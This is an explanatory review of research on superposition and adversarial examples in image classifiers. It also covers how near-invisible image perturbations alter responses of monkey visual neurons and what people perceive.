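Now suppose the directions spread out evenly, so that WWᵀ is a constant c times the identity matrix. Mathematicians call this arrangement a unit-norm tight frame. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ add up to the sum of the squared lengths of all the directions, which is m. The diagonal entries of c times the identity add up to cn. So c = m/n, and the sensitivity is

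√(m/n).

Three features in two dimensions give √1.5 again, and eight features per dimension give √8, or about 2.83.

Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because a readout should move when its own stored value changes. The overlaps alone contribute √(m/n − 1), which matters more for fragility because it measures how far the readout can move while the stored value f_j stays fixed.

| Features per dimension | Sensitivity to all changes | Sensitivity with f_j fixed |
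|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 2.65 |

Even spacing is the best case, since any other arrangement of unit-length directions raises the root-mean-square sensitivity across features. There is also some reason to expect even spacing. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Spectral Superposition* that when a network uses its full capacity, its features must fall into separate groups, each a tight frame within its own dimensions. They verified full use only in toy networks, finding it in nearly all of the 3,200 they trained.

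In a tight frame, the worst-case change to the other features moves the layer's activity exactly along w_j, producing the same activity as an increase in feature j. Later layers, and any probe or SAE that reads only this layer, therefore could not distinguish the false signal from a real one.

### Why ordinary inputs hide the problem

If a layer stores 4,096 evenly spread features in 512 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.04. When ten other features are active at the value 1 and their overlaps have random signs, they disturb a feature's readout by about 0.13. A small negative offset before the ReLU removes most of that disturbance, so the readout looks clean.

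An attacker can instead change all 4,095 other features slightly, raising those with positive overlaps and lowering those with negative ones. If the perturbation's L2 norm is a tenth of the original input's, or about 0.32, the typical feature changes by 0.005, but the readout moves by 0.84, most of the way from absent to present. A random perturbation of the same size moves the readout by about 0.01.

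Recent theory finds a similar gap between typical and worst cases. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), a layer with d dimensions can handle almost all patterns with on the order of d active features, but it can handle every pattern only when no more than about √d features are active. Ignoring constants, a layer with 10,000 dimensions would have limits of 10,000 and 100 active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) explains that the second limit is lower because interference must be suppressed for every possible combination of active features at once.

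Interference can also help a network. If fur and ears usually appear together, an overlap between their directions lets each strengthen the readout of the other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that networks can use this constructive interference when features are correlated. The benefit weakens on inputs whose correlations differ from those in the training data, and an adversarial perturbation can produce combinations of features that never occur in that data.

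The √(m/n) formula shows how superposition can amplify small changes to the stored feature values, but it does not predict how sensitive a real unit is to pixels. An attacker who alters a photograph can change only its pixels, and earlier layers determine which feature changes a pixel change of a given size can produce. If the attacker could change the layer's activity directly, a change of size ε would move any readout by at most ε, however many features shared the layer.

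### Tests in toy models

In toy models, the inputs are the feature values, so this limit doesn't apply. Elhage and colleagues computed the worst perturbation for each feature, limited to 10% of the average input's L2 norm, and applied the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. This agrees with the derivation if vulnerability means squared error, because the square of √(m/n) is m/n. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

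Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and suggested that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. One of their four lines of evidence is theoretical. They argued that superposition could explain why adversarial examples exist, look like noise and transfer between networks, and why adversarial training has drawbacks but makes networks easier to interpret. It could also explain the results of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments, if perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful patterns. This theoretical argument is the weakest of the four, because the facts were already known and other accounts also explain several of them.

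For their second line of evidence, Gorton and Lewis varied superposition and measured robustness. They trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying the share of features active on each input from 100% down to 10%. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for one unexplained dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

The third reverses the experiment by training networks to be robust and then measuring their superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and features in ordinary networks overlapped about twice as much on average as those in robust ones. But robust networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

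Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. In their toy task, the input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to pass it through a narrow layer and then name the class with the most evidence. They derived the best attack from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the perturbations that a standard search found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions.

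When the group made the layer wide enough to give every class its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With the layer fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four.

The toy task also shows when perturbations transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Interference can therefore produce both perturbations that fool many networks and those, like Nakkiran's, that fool only one.

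These experiments show that superposition is enough to make small networks vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say they have not shown that it is necessary.

### Tests in image classifiers

The fourth line of evidence from Gorton and Lewis compares ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in such networks, because their true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained SAEs on each network and used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition, reasoning that a layer with more overlapping features is harder to reconstruct from a few latents. For the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately.

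The error could also fall because the layer's activity varies in fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap. Gorton and Lewis could think of no change besides reduced superposition that would lower the error. The experiment also changes robustness and observes the stand-in for superposition, so even a perfect measurement would not show that reducing superposition in ResNet18 makes it robust.

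They also counted active latents on attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under a strong attack. The increases were much smaller in earlier stages, and a weaker one-step attack barely changed the count in the last stage. An attack that works by activating many interfering features should have this effect. But any attack that pushes activity outside the range on which the SAE was trained might also have it, so the count alone can't show that interference is the cause.

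Stevinson and colleagues avoided SAEs by studying the last step of classification, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before that step. In one example, a perturbation that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well when the layer was narrow. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

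The same networks provide some of the best evidence against superposition as the main cause. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after perturbations of at most 2/255 per pixel value.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The group used these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't simply a result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with width. But making the network wide enough for its classes barely helped against attack. Under attack, the widest network kept only about 15% of its ordinary accuracy, less than the 20% that the narrowest kept. Interference between class directions shaped the attacks in narrow networks, but removing most of it left another weakness that attacks could exploit just as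 well. That weakness could be interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, or something else.

### Does adversarial training work by reducing superposition?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it should if superposition were the main cause of fragility. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses by measuring how evenly an SAE's activity spreads over its latents. In toy models where the true number was known, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

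On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. On tasks with ten classes, it lowered the number by as much as 60%, although large networks gained features even there. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues concluded that adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and forces other networks to drop features.

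This may be compatible with the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder than CIFAR-10, so a network of the same size has less capacity to spare. Both studies depend on SAEs, and neither measures how much features overlap in a real network. A layer could hold more features and still have less of the interference that matters to an attacker. But the results show that a more robust network does not always have fewer features in superposition.

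In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features adversarial training removes. The toy network again had 20 dimensions for 100 features. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and labelled them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labelled them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of four sparsity levels, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

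The set-up makes this match likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's size, and the robust features account for nearly all of that size. At the highest sparsity level, the budget is about 0.95, while no non-robust feature can exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or imitate any of the 70 non-robust features using only part of the budget, so storing them would be of little use to a network trained to withstand the attack.

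The experiment also suggests a different order of cause and effect. The 70 features would have been fragile even if each had its own dimension, because their inputs were so faint. Adversarial training removed them, which lowered superposition because fewer features remained. Superposition and robustness can therefore change together even when interference did not cause the original fragility.

### What each account predicts about a fragile feature

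Suppose a unit that people describe as a dog-head detector responds strongly to a slightly altered photograph of a car. If interference caused the response, the network does have a direction for dog heads, and many small changes in unrelated features have added up along it. The description is correct about what the network stores in that direction, but it leaves out the unit's response to interference from other features.

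If a non-robust pattern that correlates with dogs caused the unit to activate, the unit is responding correctly to evidence it learned to use. The label "dog head" then describes only the visible part of what the unit detects, and a complete description would also include the non-robust pattern.

Experiments can help distinguish the two accounts. If the cause is interference, the effect should shrink in a wider network, and the same perturbation should disturb many features unrelated to dogs. If the cause is a predictive pattern, the effect should persist in a wider network, and a new network should be able to learn the pattern from the perturbed images. Transfer to other networks is weaker evidence, because networks trained on similar data can develop similar overlaps as well as learn similar patterns.

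Stevinson and colleagues point out that a feature may be brittle if its direction overlaps with those that affect the decision, and robust if it does not. For example, a faint pattern that helps the network recognise trucks could have a direction that overlaps with the one for dog heads. A perturbation that strengthened this pattern would then activate the dog-head unit, even though the pattern, while real and predictive, has nothing to do with dogs. This resembles the contamination that Goh described, except that the contaminating pattern is useful to the network for another purpose.

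## Visual neurons in monkeys: clear preferences and sharp local responses

Neuroscientists describe neurons much as interpretability researchers describe units, by finding out what makes them respond. They have studied object recognition mostly in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that monkeys and people use for this task. Some IT neurons respond to faces, others to hands or particular shapes. These preferences survive very large changes to an image, so few neuroscientists expected a faint change to disturb them.

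IT neurons tolerate changes in an object's size, position and viewpoint. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, found that within each response, neurons become tolerant to changes in size and position first, then to rotation and viewpoint. The strength of the response can still vary with these changes. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, found that the most selective neurons were sharply tuned to size, position and orientation but preferred the same shapes when these changed.

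Clutter also affects IT neurons less than one might expect. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus affects it. *Finding and recognizing objects in natural scenes* reports that an IT neuron's receptive field is about 70 degrees across when a single object appears on a blank screen. In a complex scene, it can shrink to a radius of 8 degrees around an object 5 degrees wide, which excludes most of the surroundings.

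These changes are large when measured in pixels. Sliding a face sideways alters thousands of values, and changing 5,000 values by 0.1 each has an L2 size of about 7. But moving, resizing and turning an object are only a few of the ways an image can change. A neuron could tolerate all three and still respond sharply to a much smaller change of another kind. Experimenters had no good way to find such a change, because nobody can compute a living neuron's gradient and random noise rarely comes near the worst case.

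### Searching for the worst case in a brain

Guo and colleagues solved this problem by attacking a model of the neurons and then showing the resulting images to a monkey. They recorded from 21 sites in its IT cortex. Each site picked up the spikes (electrical pulses) of several neighbouring cells. The model was an adversarially trained ResNet50 with a linear readout from a late layer to 21 outputs, one per site.

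On the first day, the model's readout weights were random. The group took 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and used gradient search on the model to find changes that would raise or lower the response at each site. They kept whichever change had the larger predicted effect. The monkey then saw the original and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each, while the researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appeared. They then retrained the whole model on the recorded responses and used it to compute the next day's perturbations on new photographs.

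They ran this loop for six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the changes in neural response caused by perturbations of L2 size 1 grew 2.7-fold. These changes were much larger than those caused by random noise of the same size or by blending in a little of another photograph. Adaptation to a repeated picture is unlikely to explain them, because an average of 25 minutes passed between each photograph and its altered version.

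The group used normalised sensitivity to compare the IT sites with units in the last layer before the output of three networks. In a standard ResNet50, worst-case perturbations moved units by more than ten times their ordinary standard deviation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. But units in the other two networks, which were adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

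The neurons are probably more sensitive than this. The researchers had to search for perturbations using a model that only approximated the neurons, so they likely missed the most effective ones. With the networks, they could search directly on the units they were measuring.

Their estimate is also on the conservative side. Spike counts vary between showings of the same image, so averaging the absolute changes would give a positive result even if the perturbations did nothing. The group instead used the previous day's model to predict whether each response would rise or fall, and counted changes in the wrong direction as negative. For example, if three perturbations are predicted to raise a response and the measured changes are +10, +10 and −4 spikes per second, the estimate is about 5.3, whereas the average absolute change is 8.

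A better model of the neurons would therefore tend to raise their measured sensitivity, leaving the adversarially trained units more robust. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond one monkey and 21 sites, and a site that pools several cells may be more or less sensitive than each cell alone.

### Dogs that look like pressure gauges to a neuron

Guo and colleagues next tested whether a site's category preference is stable. They used unaltered photographs to find the ImageNet categories that drew the strongest and weakest responses from each site. One site preferred pressure gauges and responded weakly to dogs. The researchers then perturbed pictures of dogs to raise that site's response.

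At that site, an L2 change of 2.5 was enough to raise the response to dogs to the level for gauges. Spread evenly, this changes each pixel value by about 1.6 brightness steps. Guo and colleagues give the average change needed across sites as slightly over 2.5 in their main text, but as 4.0 in a figure caption covering 17 sites. Even the larger average is only 2.6 brightness steps per value.

With alterations of L2 size 10, altered pictures from non-preferred categories drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the sites' most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually did not look like members of the preferred category, much like the images that activated the bird-head unit in VGG-16 without containing a bird.

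The average did not depend on a few unusual cells or photographs. Every site became more responsive to perturbations as the budget grew from 1 to 10. The group also tested three sites on 100 photographs with extra repetitions, and most photographs showed the same trend. Effective perturbations evidently exist close to almost any image.

The 51% detection rate applies to perturbations of L2 size 1, and the group reports no rate for the sizes that reversed a preference. In a pilot test for *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found that people did not notice noise of L2 size 5. That suggests changes of size 2.5 to 4 could also go unnoticed, although they computed their perturbations on different models. There is good evidence that invisible changes alter IT neurons' responses, but more indirect evidence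 that they can reverse the neurons' preferences.

Guo and colleagues concluded that category selectivity is "not a locally stable functional property" of a single neuron. They thought this cast doubt on the long-standing practice of cataloguing IT neurons by their preferred objects.

### Can perception be steadier than its neurons?

Guo and colleagues suggested two explanations for why primate vision seems robust even though the neurons behind it do not. Monkeys' recognition may also be fragile, in ways that only a similar search on behaviour would reveal. Alternatively, the IT population as a whole or a later brain area may correct the errors of single neurons.

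Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox. They argued that one would arise only if IT coded categories sparsely, with a few neurons carrying each category, because an image that disrupted those neurons' responses would then also fool the monkey. If the monkey still recognised the dog, its brain must read the category from a pattern across many neurons. They added that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

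Suppose a later brain area averages 100 neurons whose responses vary independently across images, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.1. A perturbation that moves one neuron by 3 and doesn't change the others moves the average by 0.03, or 0.3 of its standard deviation. Another perturbation might move every neuron by 0.1 in the same direction. That would move the average by 0.1, a full standard deviation, even though no single neuron would look fragile.

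So sensitive neurons do not imply fragile perception. But the experiment did not establish that the monkey's perception was stable. Lonnqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the monkey was not fooled, and the monkey only had to hold its gaze while pictures appeared. Their reply also does not undermine the narrower finding that a site that prefers gauges responds just as strongly to some pictures of dogs.

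### How smooth a population code can be

A mathematical theory also describes how sharply a whole population of neurons can respond. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) divided the activity of many neurons into uncorrelated patterns, called principal components, and ranked them by how much they vary between images. These ranked variances form the population's variance spectrum. If the variance of the nth pattern is proportional to n^(−α), a larger α means the spectrum falls more steeply.

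Stringer and colleagues proved that a population code can be smooth only if its spectrum falls fast enough. Smooth here means that sufficiently small changes in the input produce proportionally small changes in activity. The critical exponent is

α_c = 1 + 2/D,

where D is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary.

The case of a single dimension shows where this comes from. Suppose the input is an angle θ, such as the orientation of a line, and the population contains the pair of patterns

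n^(−α/2)·cos(nθ) and n^(−α/2)·sin(nθ)

for every whole number n up to N. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) use this model in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information in an optimal* fashion. The factor n^(−α/2) gives each pattern a variance proportional to n^(−α). When θ changes slightly, the nth pair changes at the rate n·n^(−α/2), because patterns with a larger n oscillate faster. Adding the squared rates gives the squared sensitivity of the whole population,

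S² = Σ n^(2−α), for n from 1 to N.

As N grows, this sum stays finite only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/D with D = 1. The table gives S for three exponents.

| Exponent α | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The total variance of the responses stays below 1.7 in every case. So with an exponent of 2, the fast patterns add almost nothing to the size of the population's responses but account for most of its reaction to small changes. The checkerboard component of the mixed brightness detector has the same effect.

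Photographs vary in so many dimensions that the critical exponent is close to 1. In the visual cortex of awake mice, Stringer and colleagues found that the variance fell roughly as 1/n, an exponent of about 1, which puts the code near the limit for a smooth code. The exponent stayed there when they removed the photographs' own power-law spectrum. It rose, as the theory predicts, when they used images that varied in fewer dimensions.

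Later measurements differ. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) used new methods to separate signal from noise in mouse recordings and found two power-law exponents, with the later patterns falling off faster than Stringer and colleagues had thought. That would make the code smoother and concentrate it in fewer patterns. But in people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a single power law across nearly four orders of magnitude.

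Even an exact exponent would not determine how much an IT neuron's response changes when an image changes by an L2 size of 1. The theorem applies to very large populations and vanishingly small changes, and a smooth code can still be steep. The mouse recordings also come from the primary visual cortex, an early stage of processing. A smooth population code is therefore compatible with the sharp responses that Guo and colleagues found.

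A code that is not smooth may still work well. Tatsukawa and Teramae calculated the Fisher information of their model population, which limits how precisely any unbiased decoder can estimate the input. It stayed constant when the exponent dropped below the critical value, although they had expected it to fall. A decoder can rely on the slow, high-variance patterns and largely ignore the fast ones. In simulations, removing the neurons that carried the fastest patterns barely affected accuracy until few other neurons were left. Tatsukawa and Teramae suggest that brains stay near the critical exponent because a lower one would use more energy without adding information.

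Their model adds random noise, so it does not test worst-case perturbations, but it shows how a stable estimate can come from a population with very sensitive parts. The mouse data are consistent with this. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry* found that the dominant population patterns carried visual features with far higher fidelity than single neurons did. Models also predicted those patterns more than 25% better.

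### Moving several sites at once

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tested how precisely image changes can control a group of IT sites. They ran six experiments in three macaques, typically with about ten sites each. On the first day they recorded responses to natural images. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained network to the sites and computed perturbations for new images. On the second day they showed the monkeys the new images with and without the perturbations.

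The group searched for perturbations that would each increase activity in a target direction, either a single site or a combination of sites, while keeping predicted side effects on other activity within 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. They scaled and decorrelated the responses so that one standard deviation meant the same for every site and four standard deviations covered roughly the full range of responses to natural images.

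The network model predicted that no fixed perturbation would have a consistent effect when added to many images. Perturbations computed separately for each image worked much better. In one experiment with seven sites and 50 images, the group targeted three sites in turn and raised their responses by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations on average. The first site normally fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second in response to the photographs, but averaged 514 for the perturbed versions. The changes at the other sites were typically close to zero.

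Combinations of sites were harder to control. Across four experiments with ten target directions each, the average shift was 2.7 standard deviations, or about two thirds of the natural range. For single images, the intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the side effects. That ratio rose to 4.9 when the researchers averaged activity over images, because the side effects pointed in different directions for different images and partly cancelled. A later brain area that combined activity over several glances might therefore receive a cleaner signal than the one recorded at any single moment.

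The group also showed sequences of eight views of the same scene, each for about as long as a natural glance. The shifts were nearly as large as with randomly ordered pictures, at 2.9 and 3.2 standard deviations.

The model consistently predicted larger and more precise shifts than the monkeys' neurons showed. To see how much of the gap could come from fitting errors, the researchers replaced the monkey with simulated neurons taken from the same network. Even with as much fitting data as ImageNet provides, the ratio of intended shift to side effects was five times lower than predicted. Imperfect fitting can evidently make perturbations much less effective than they could be, which supports reading Guo and colleagues' figure as a lower bound.

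The shifts in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Gaziv and colleagues' search limited the side effects in the neurons, whereas Guo and colleagues limited the L2 size of the image change. Gaziv and colleagues describe their perturbations as nearly imperceptible, based on looking at them rather than on a formal test.

If a strong change in IT activity leaves the picture looking the same, many neural states may correspond to one percept. Gaziv and colleagues call this degeneracy. As a simple example, suppose a later area receives only the sum of two IT neurons' responses. Raising one response by 5 and lowering the other by 5 then changes the IT state but not what the later area receives. With roughly 10 million neurons in IT, there could be many such changes.

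This remains a suggestion, because the monkeys did not report what they saw. Some changes in high-level visual cortex do affect behaviour. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes experiments in which electrically stimulating sites chosen with a model changed two macaques' choices in a visual recognition task. Image perturbations can also change what people report seeing. Testing degeneracy would require recording neurons and behaviour together, using perturbations that change the neurons' responses by a known amount.

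### Models that predict neurons but cannot move them

Researchers usually judge a model of the visual system by how well it predicts responses to new photographs. McNeal and Ratan Murty showed how much this test can miss. They fitted 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ones to brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. The scans covered areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places, and measured responses in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons.

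The models predicted the scans about equally well, but their sensitivity to perturbations differed greatly. For one standard network, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of the face area far outside its expected range. Shuffling the same perturbation removed nearly all of its effect. Perturbations changed the predictions of the adversarially trained models much less.

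The standard models were also fragile in different ways. A perturbation that strongly affected one usually had little effect on the others, and the image changes they were most sensitive to had almost nothing in common. Perturbations from adversarially trained models transferred better. When these were large enough to have a strong effect, the ones aimed at the face area made pictures look either more like faces or less like them.

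McNeal and Ratan Murty argued that the fragility of standard models suggests they differ from the brain, because a good model should ignore changes people cannot see. Guo and colleagues found that real IT sites do respond to such changes, which complicates this argument. A model's sensitivity counts against it only if neurons don't respond in the same way, and McNeal and Ratan Murty did not test this by scanning people as they viewed the perturbed images.

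Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, ran that kind of test on neurons. They recorded from face-responsive areas of IT in two macaques, and fitted a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to the same sites. Both models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps meant to raise a site's response smoothly from low to high. The table gives the correlation between the intended and recorded responses, averaged over five sites per monkey.

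| Model used to alter the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.855 | 0.711 |

The adversarially trained model mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur. The group also made images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual responses.

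A later conference abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025), describes the same kind of test with ten networks and five macaques, in IT and two earlier visual areas. The adversarially trained networks consistently controlled neurons as intended, although most of the ten networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues that also found stronger control with adversarially trained networks.

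Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain why a model can predict brain responses well but control them poorly. Because natural images vary little in fine detail, errors in a linear model's weights for such detail hardly affect its predictions. But changing an image in the direction of the weights changes the prediction most, so the same errors can dominate the altered image.

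Suppose a real neuron responds only to brightness, and a researcher models it with the mixed brightness detector. The model predicts the neuron's responses to photographs very well. But if the researcher changes an image by an L2 size of 1 along the model's weights, the model predicts a shift of 1, while the neuron's response shifts by only 0.01, the detector's weight on brightness.

According to Wang and colleagues, models that fail to control neurons tend to add fine detail to their images that the neurons barely respond to. Some of these models can still predict which images from other models will control the neurons. The theory accounts for this because the better models' images stay close to natural ones, where the failing models' faulty weights have little effect on their predictions.

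The choice of model also affects how fragile a neuron appears. Guo and colleagues compared candidate networks before their main experiment, and an adversarially trained one did best on all three of their criteria, including how well its perturbations transferred to IT neurons. If they had used a standard network to find perturbations, many would probably have relied on fine detail that the neurons ignore, and the neurons would have looked more robust than they are.

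## How far near-invisible changes shift what people see

Unlike the monkeys in these recordings, people can say what they see. Researchers have asked them whether a picture has changed, how a machine would label it, and what they think it shows. The three answers can differ. For example, someone may notice faint speckle on a photograph of a dog and guess that a machine would label it a cat, but still see a dog.

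### Noticing that a picture has changed

Tests by Guo and colleagues and by McNeal and Ratan Murty suggested that people miss changes of L2 size 1, and probably of size 5. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) instead limited how much each pixel value could change. People almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed changes of about 4 to 8 brightness steps fairly often.

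A budget is only a rough guide to visibility, though. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared the smallest differences people could notice with several measures of size, including p-norms, the family that includes L2 and L-infinity. None of the measures matched people's judgements well, so two changes of the same measured size can differ in visibility.

### Guessing what a machine will say

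Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it labelled "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% still did better than chance.

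Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the number of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often they agreed with the network. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, random guessing gets one right on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network. By that rule, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half the pictures. The table gives the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the original data.

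| Pictures and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, eight choices | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine choices | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two choices | 73.5% | 50% |
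| Altered 3D objects, two choices | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement also depended on which wrong answers people could choose. The network classified one pattern, a glowing orange curve, as a "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, because these can also contain such a curve. Across ten patterns with alternatives chosen this way, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% for random alternatives and 25% by chance. When the group replaced the patterns with less typical ones for the same categories, agreement fell below chance, although the network was just as confident. People seem mostly to have ruled out labels that did not fit a picture's colours and shapes.

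Few of these pictures resemble a photograph with a near-invisible change. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could guess a machine's answer from thousands of tiny changes spread across a photograph, because of the limits of human eyesight. They also distinguished between resembling something and appearing to be it, which matters for the later experiments. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and people need only that kind of resemblance to guess a machine's label.

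### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked people for their own judgement of perturbed pictures. They reasoned that a perturbation that fools many networks is most likely to affect people too, so they computed each one on ten networks at once. Some of these networks had an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, which is enough to notice.

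As a control, the group flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which keeps its size and texture but stops it lining up with the picture's contents. The upright perturbations fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the condition, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and puts this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

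People might make more mistakes simply because the perturbation hides part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which neither answer was right. For example, they perturbed a picture of an airplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than hide parts of the picture. But the original pictures in these trials supported neither answer, which makes a weak influence easier to detect.

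Elsayed and colleagues reported that the pictures generally did not fool people who could look without a time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an untimed version of the cat and dog task with 50 people and found an error rate of 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They thought that upright perturbations might cover details people need to tell cats from dogs, which could also explain part of the effect in brief glimpses.

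### Choosing between two near-identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three online experiments without a time limit, using perturbations of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat. Because both versions came from the same picture, participants could not choose based on its obvious content. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for how much more than 50% of the time they chose the version that networks favoured, averaged over the four perturbation sizes.

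| People | Original picture | The two versions | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | Shows the named class | Perturbed towards the class; perturbed away from it | 3 to 5 |
| 396 | Shows something else | Perturbed towards the class; same perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 |
| 389 | Shows something else | Perturbed towards the class; perturbed towards another class | 5 to 7 |

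Each design addresses a weakness in another. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more like a cat simply by sharpening the picture. The flipped control in the second matches the perturbation's size and texture, but the unflipped version looked more distorted, and people might have chosen on that basis, though a further test suggested that they had not. In the third, people saw the same pair with two different questions, such as which version looked more like a dog and which looked more like a bottle. Someone who always picked the more distorted version would give the same answer to both, so the bias would cancel out. The question is strange, though, since neither version of an omelette looks much like a cat.

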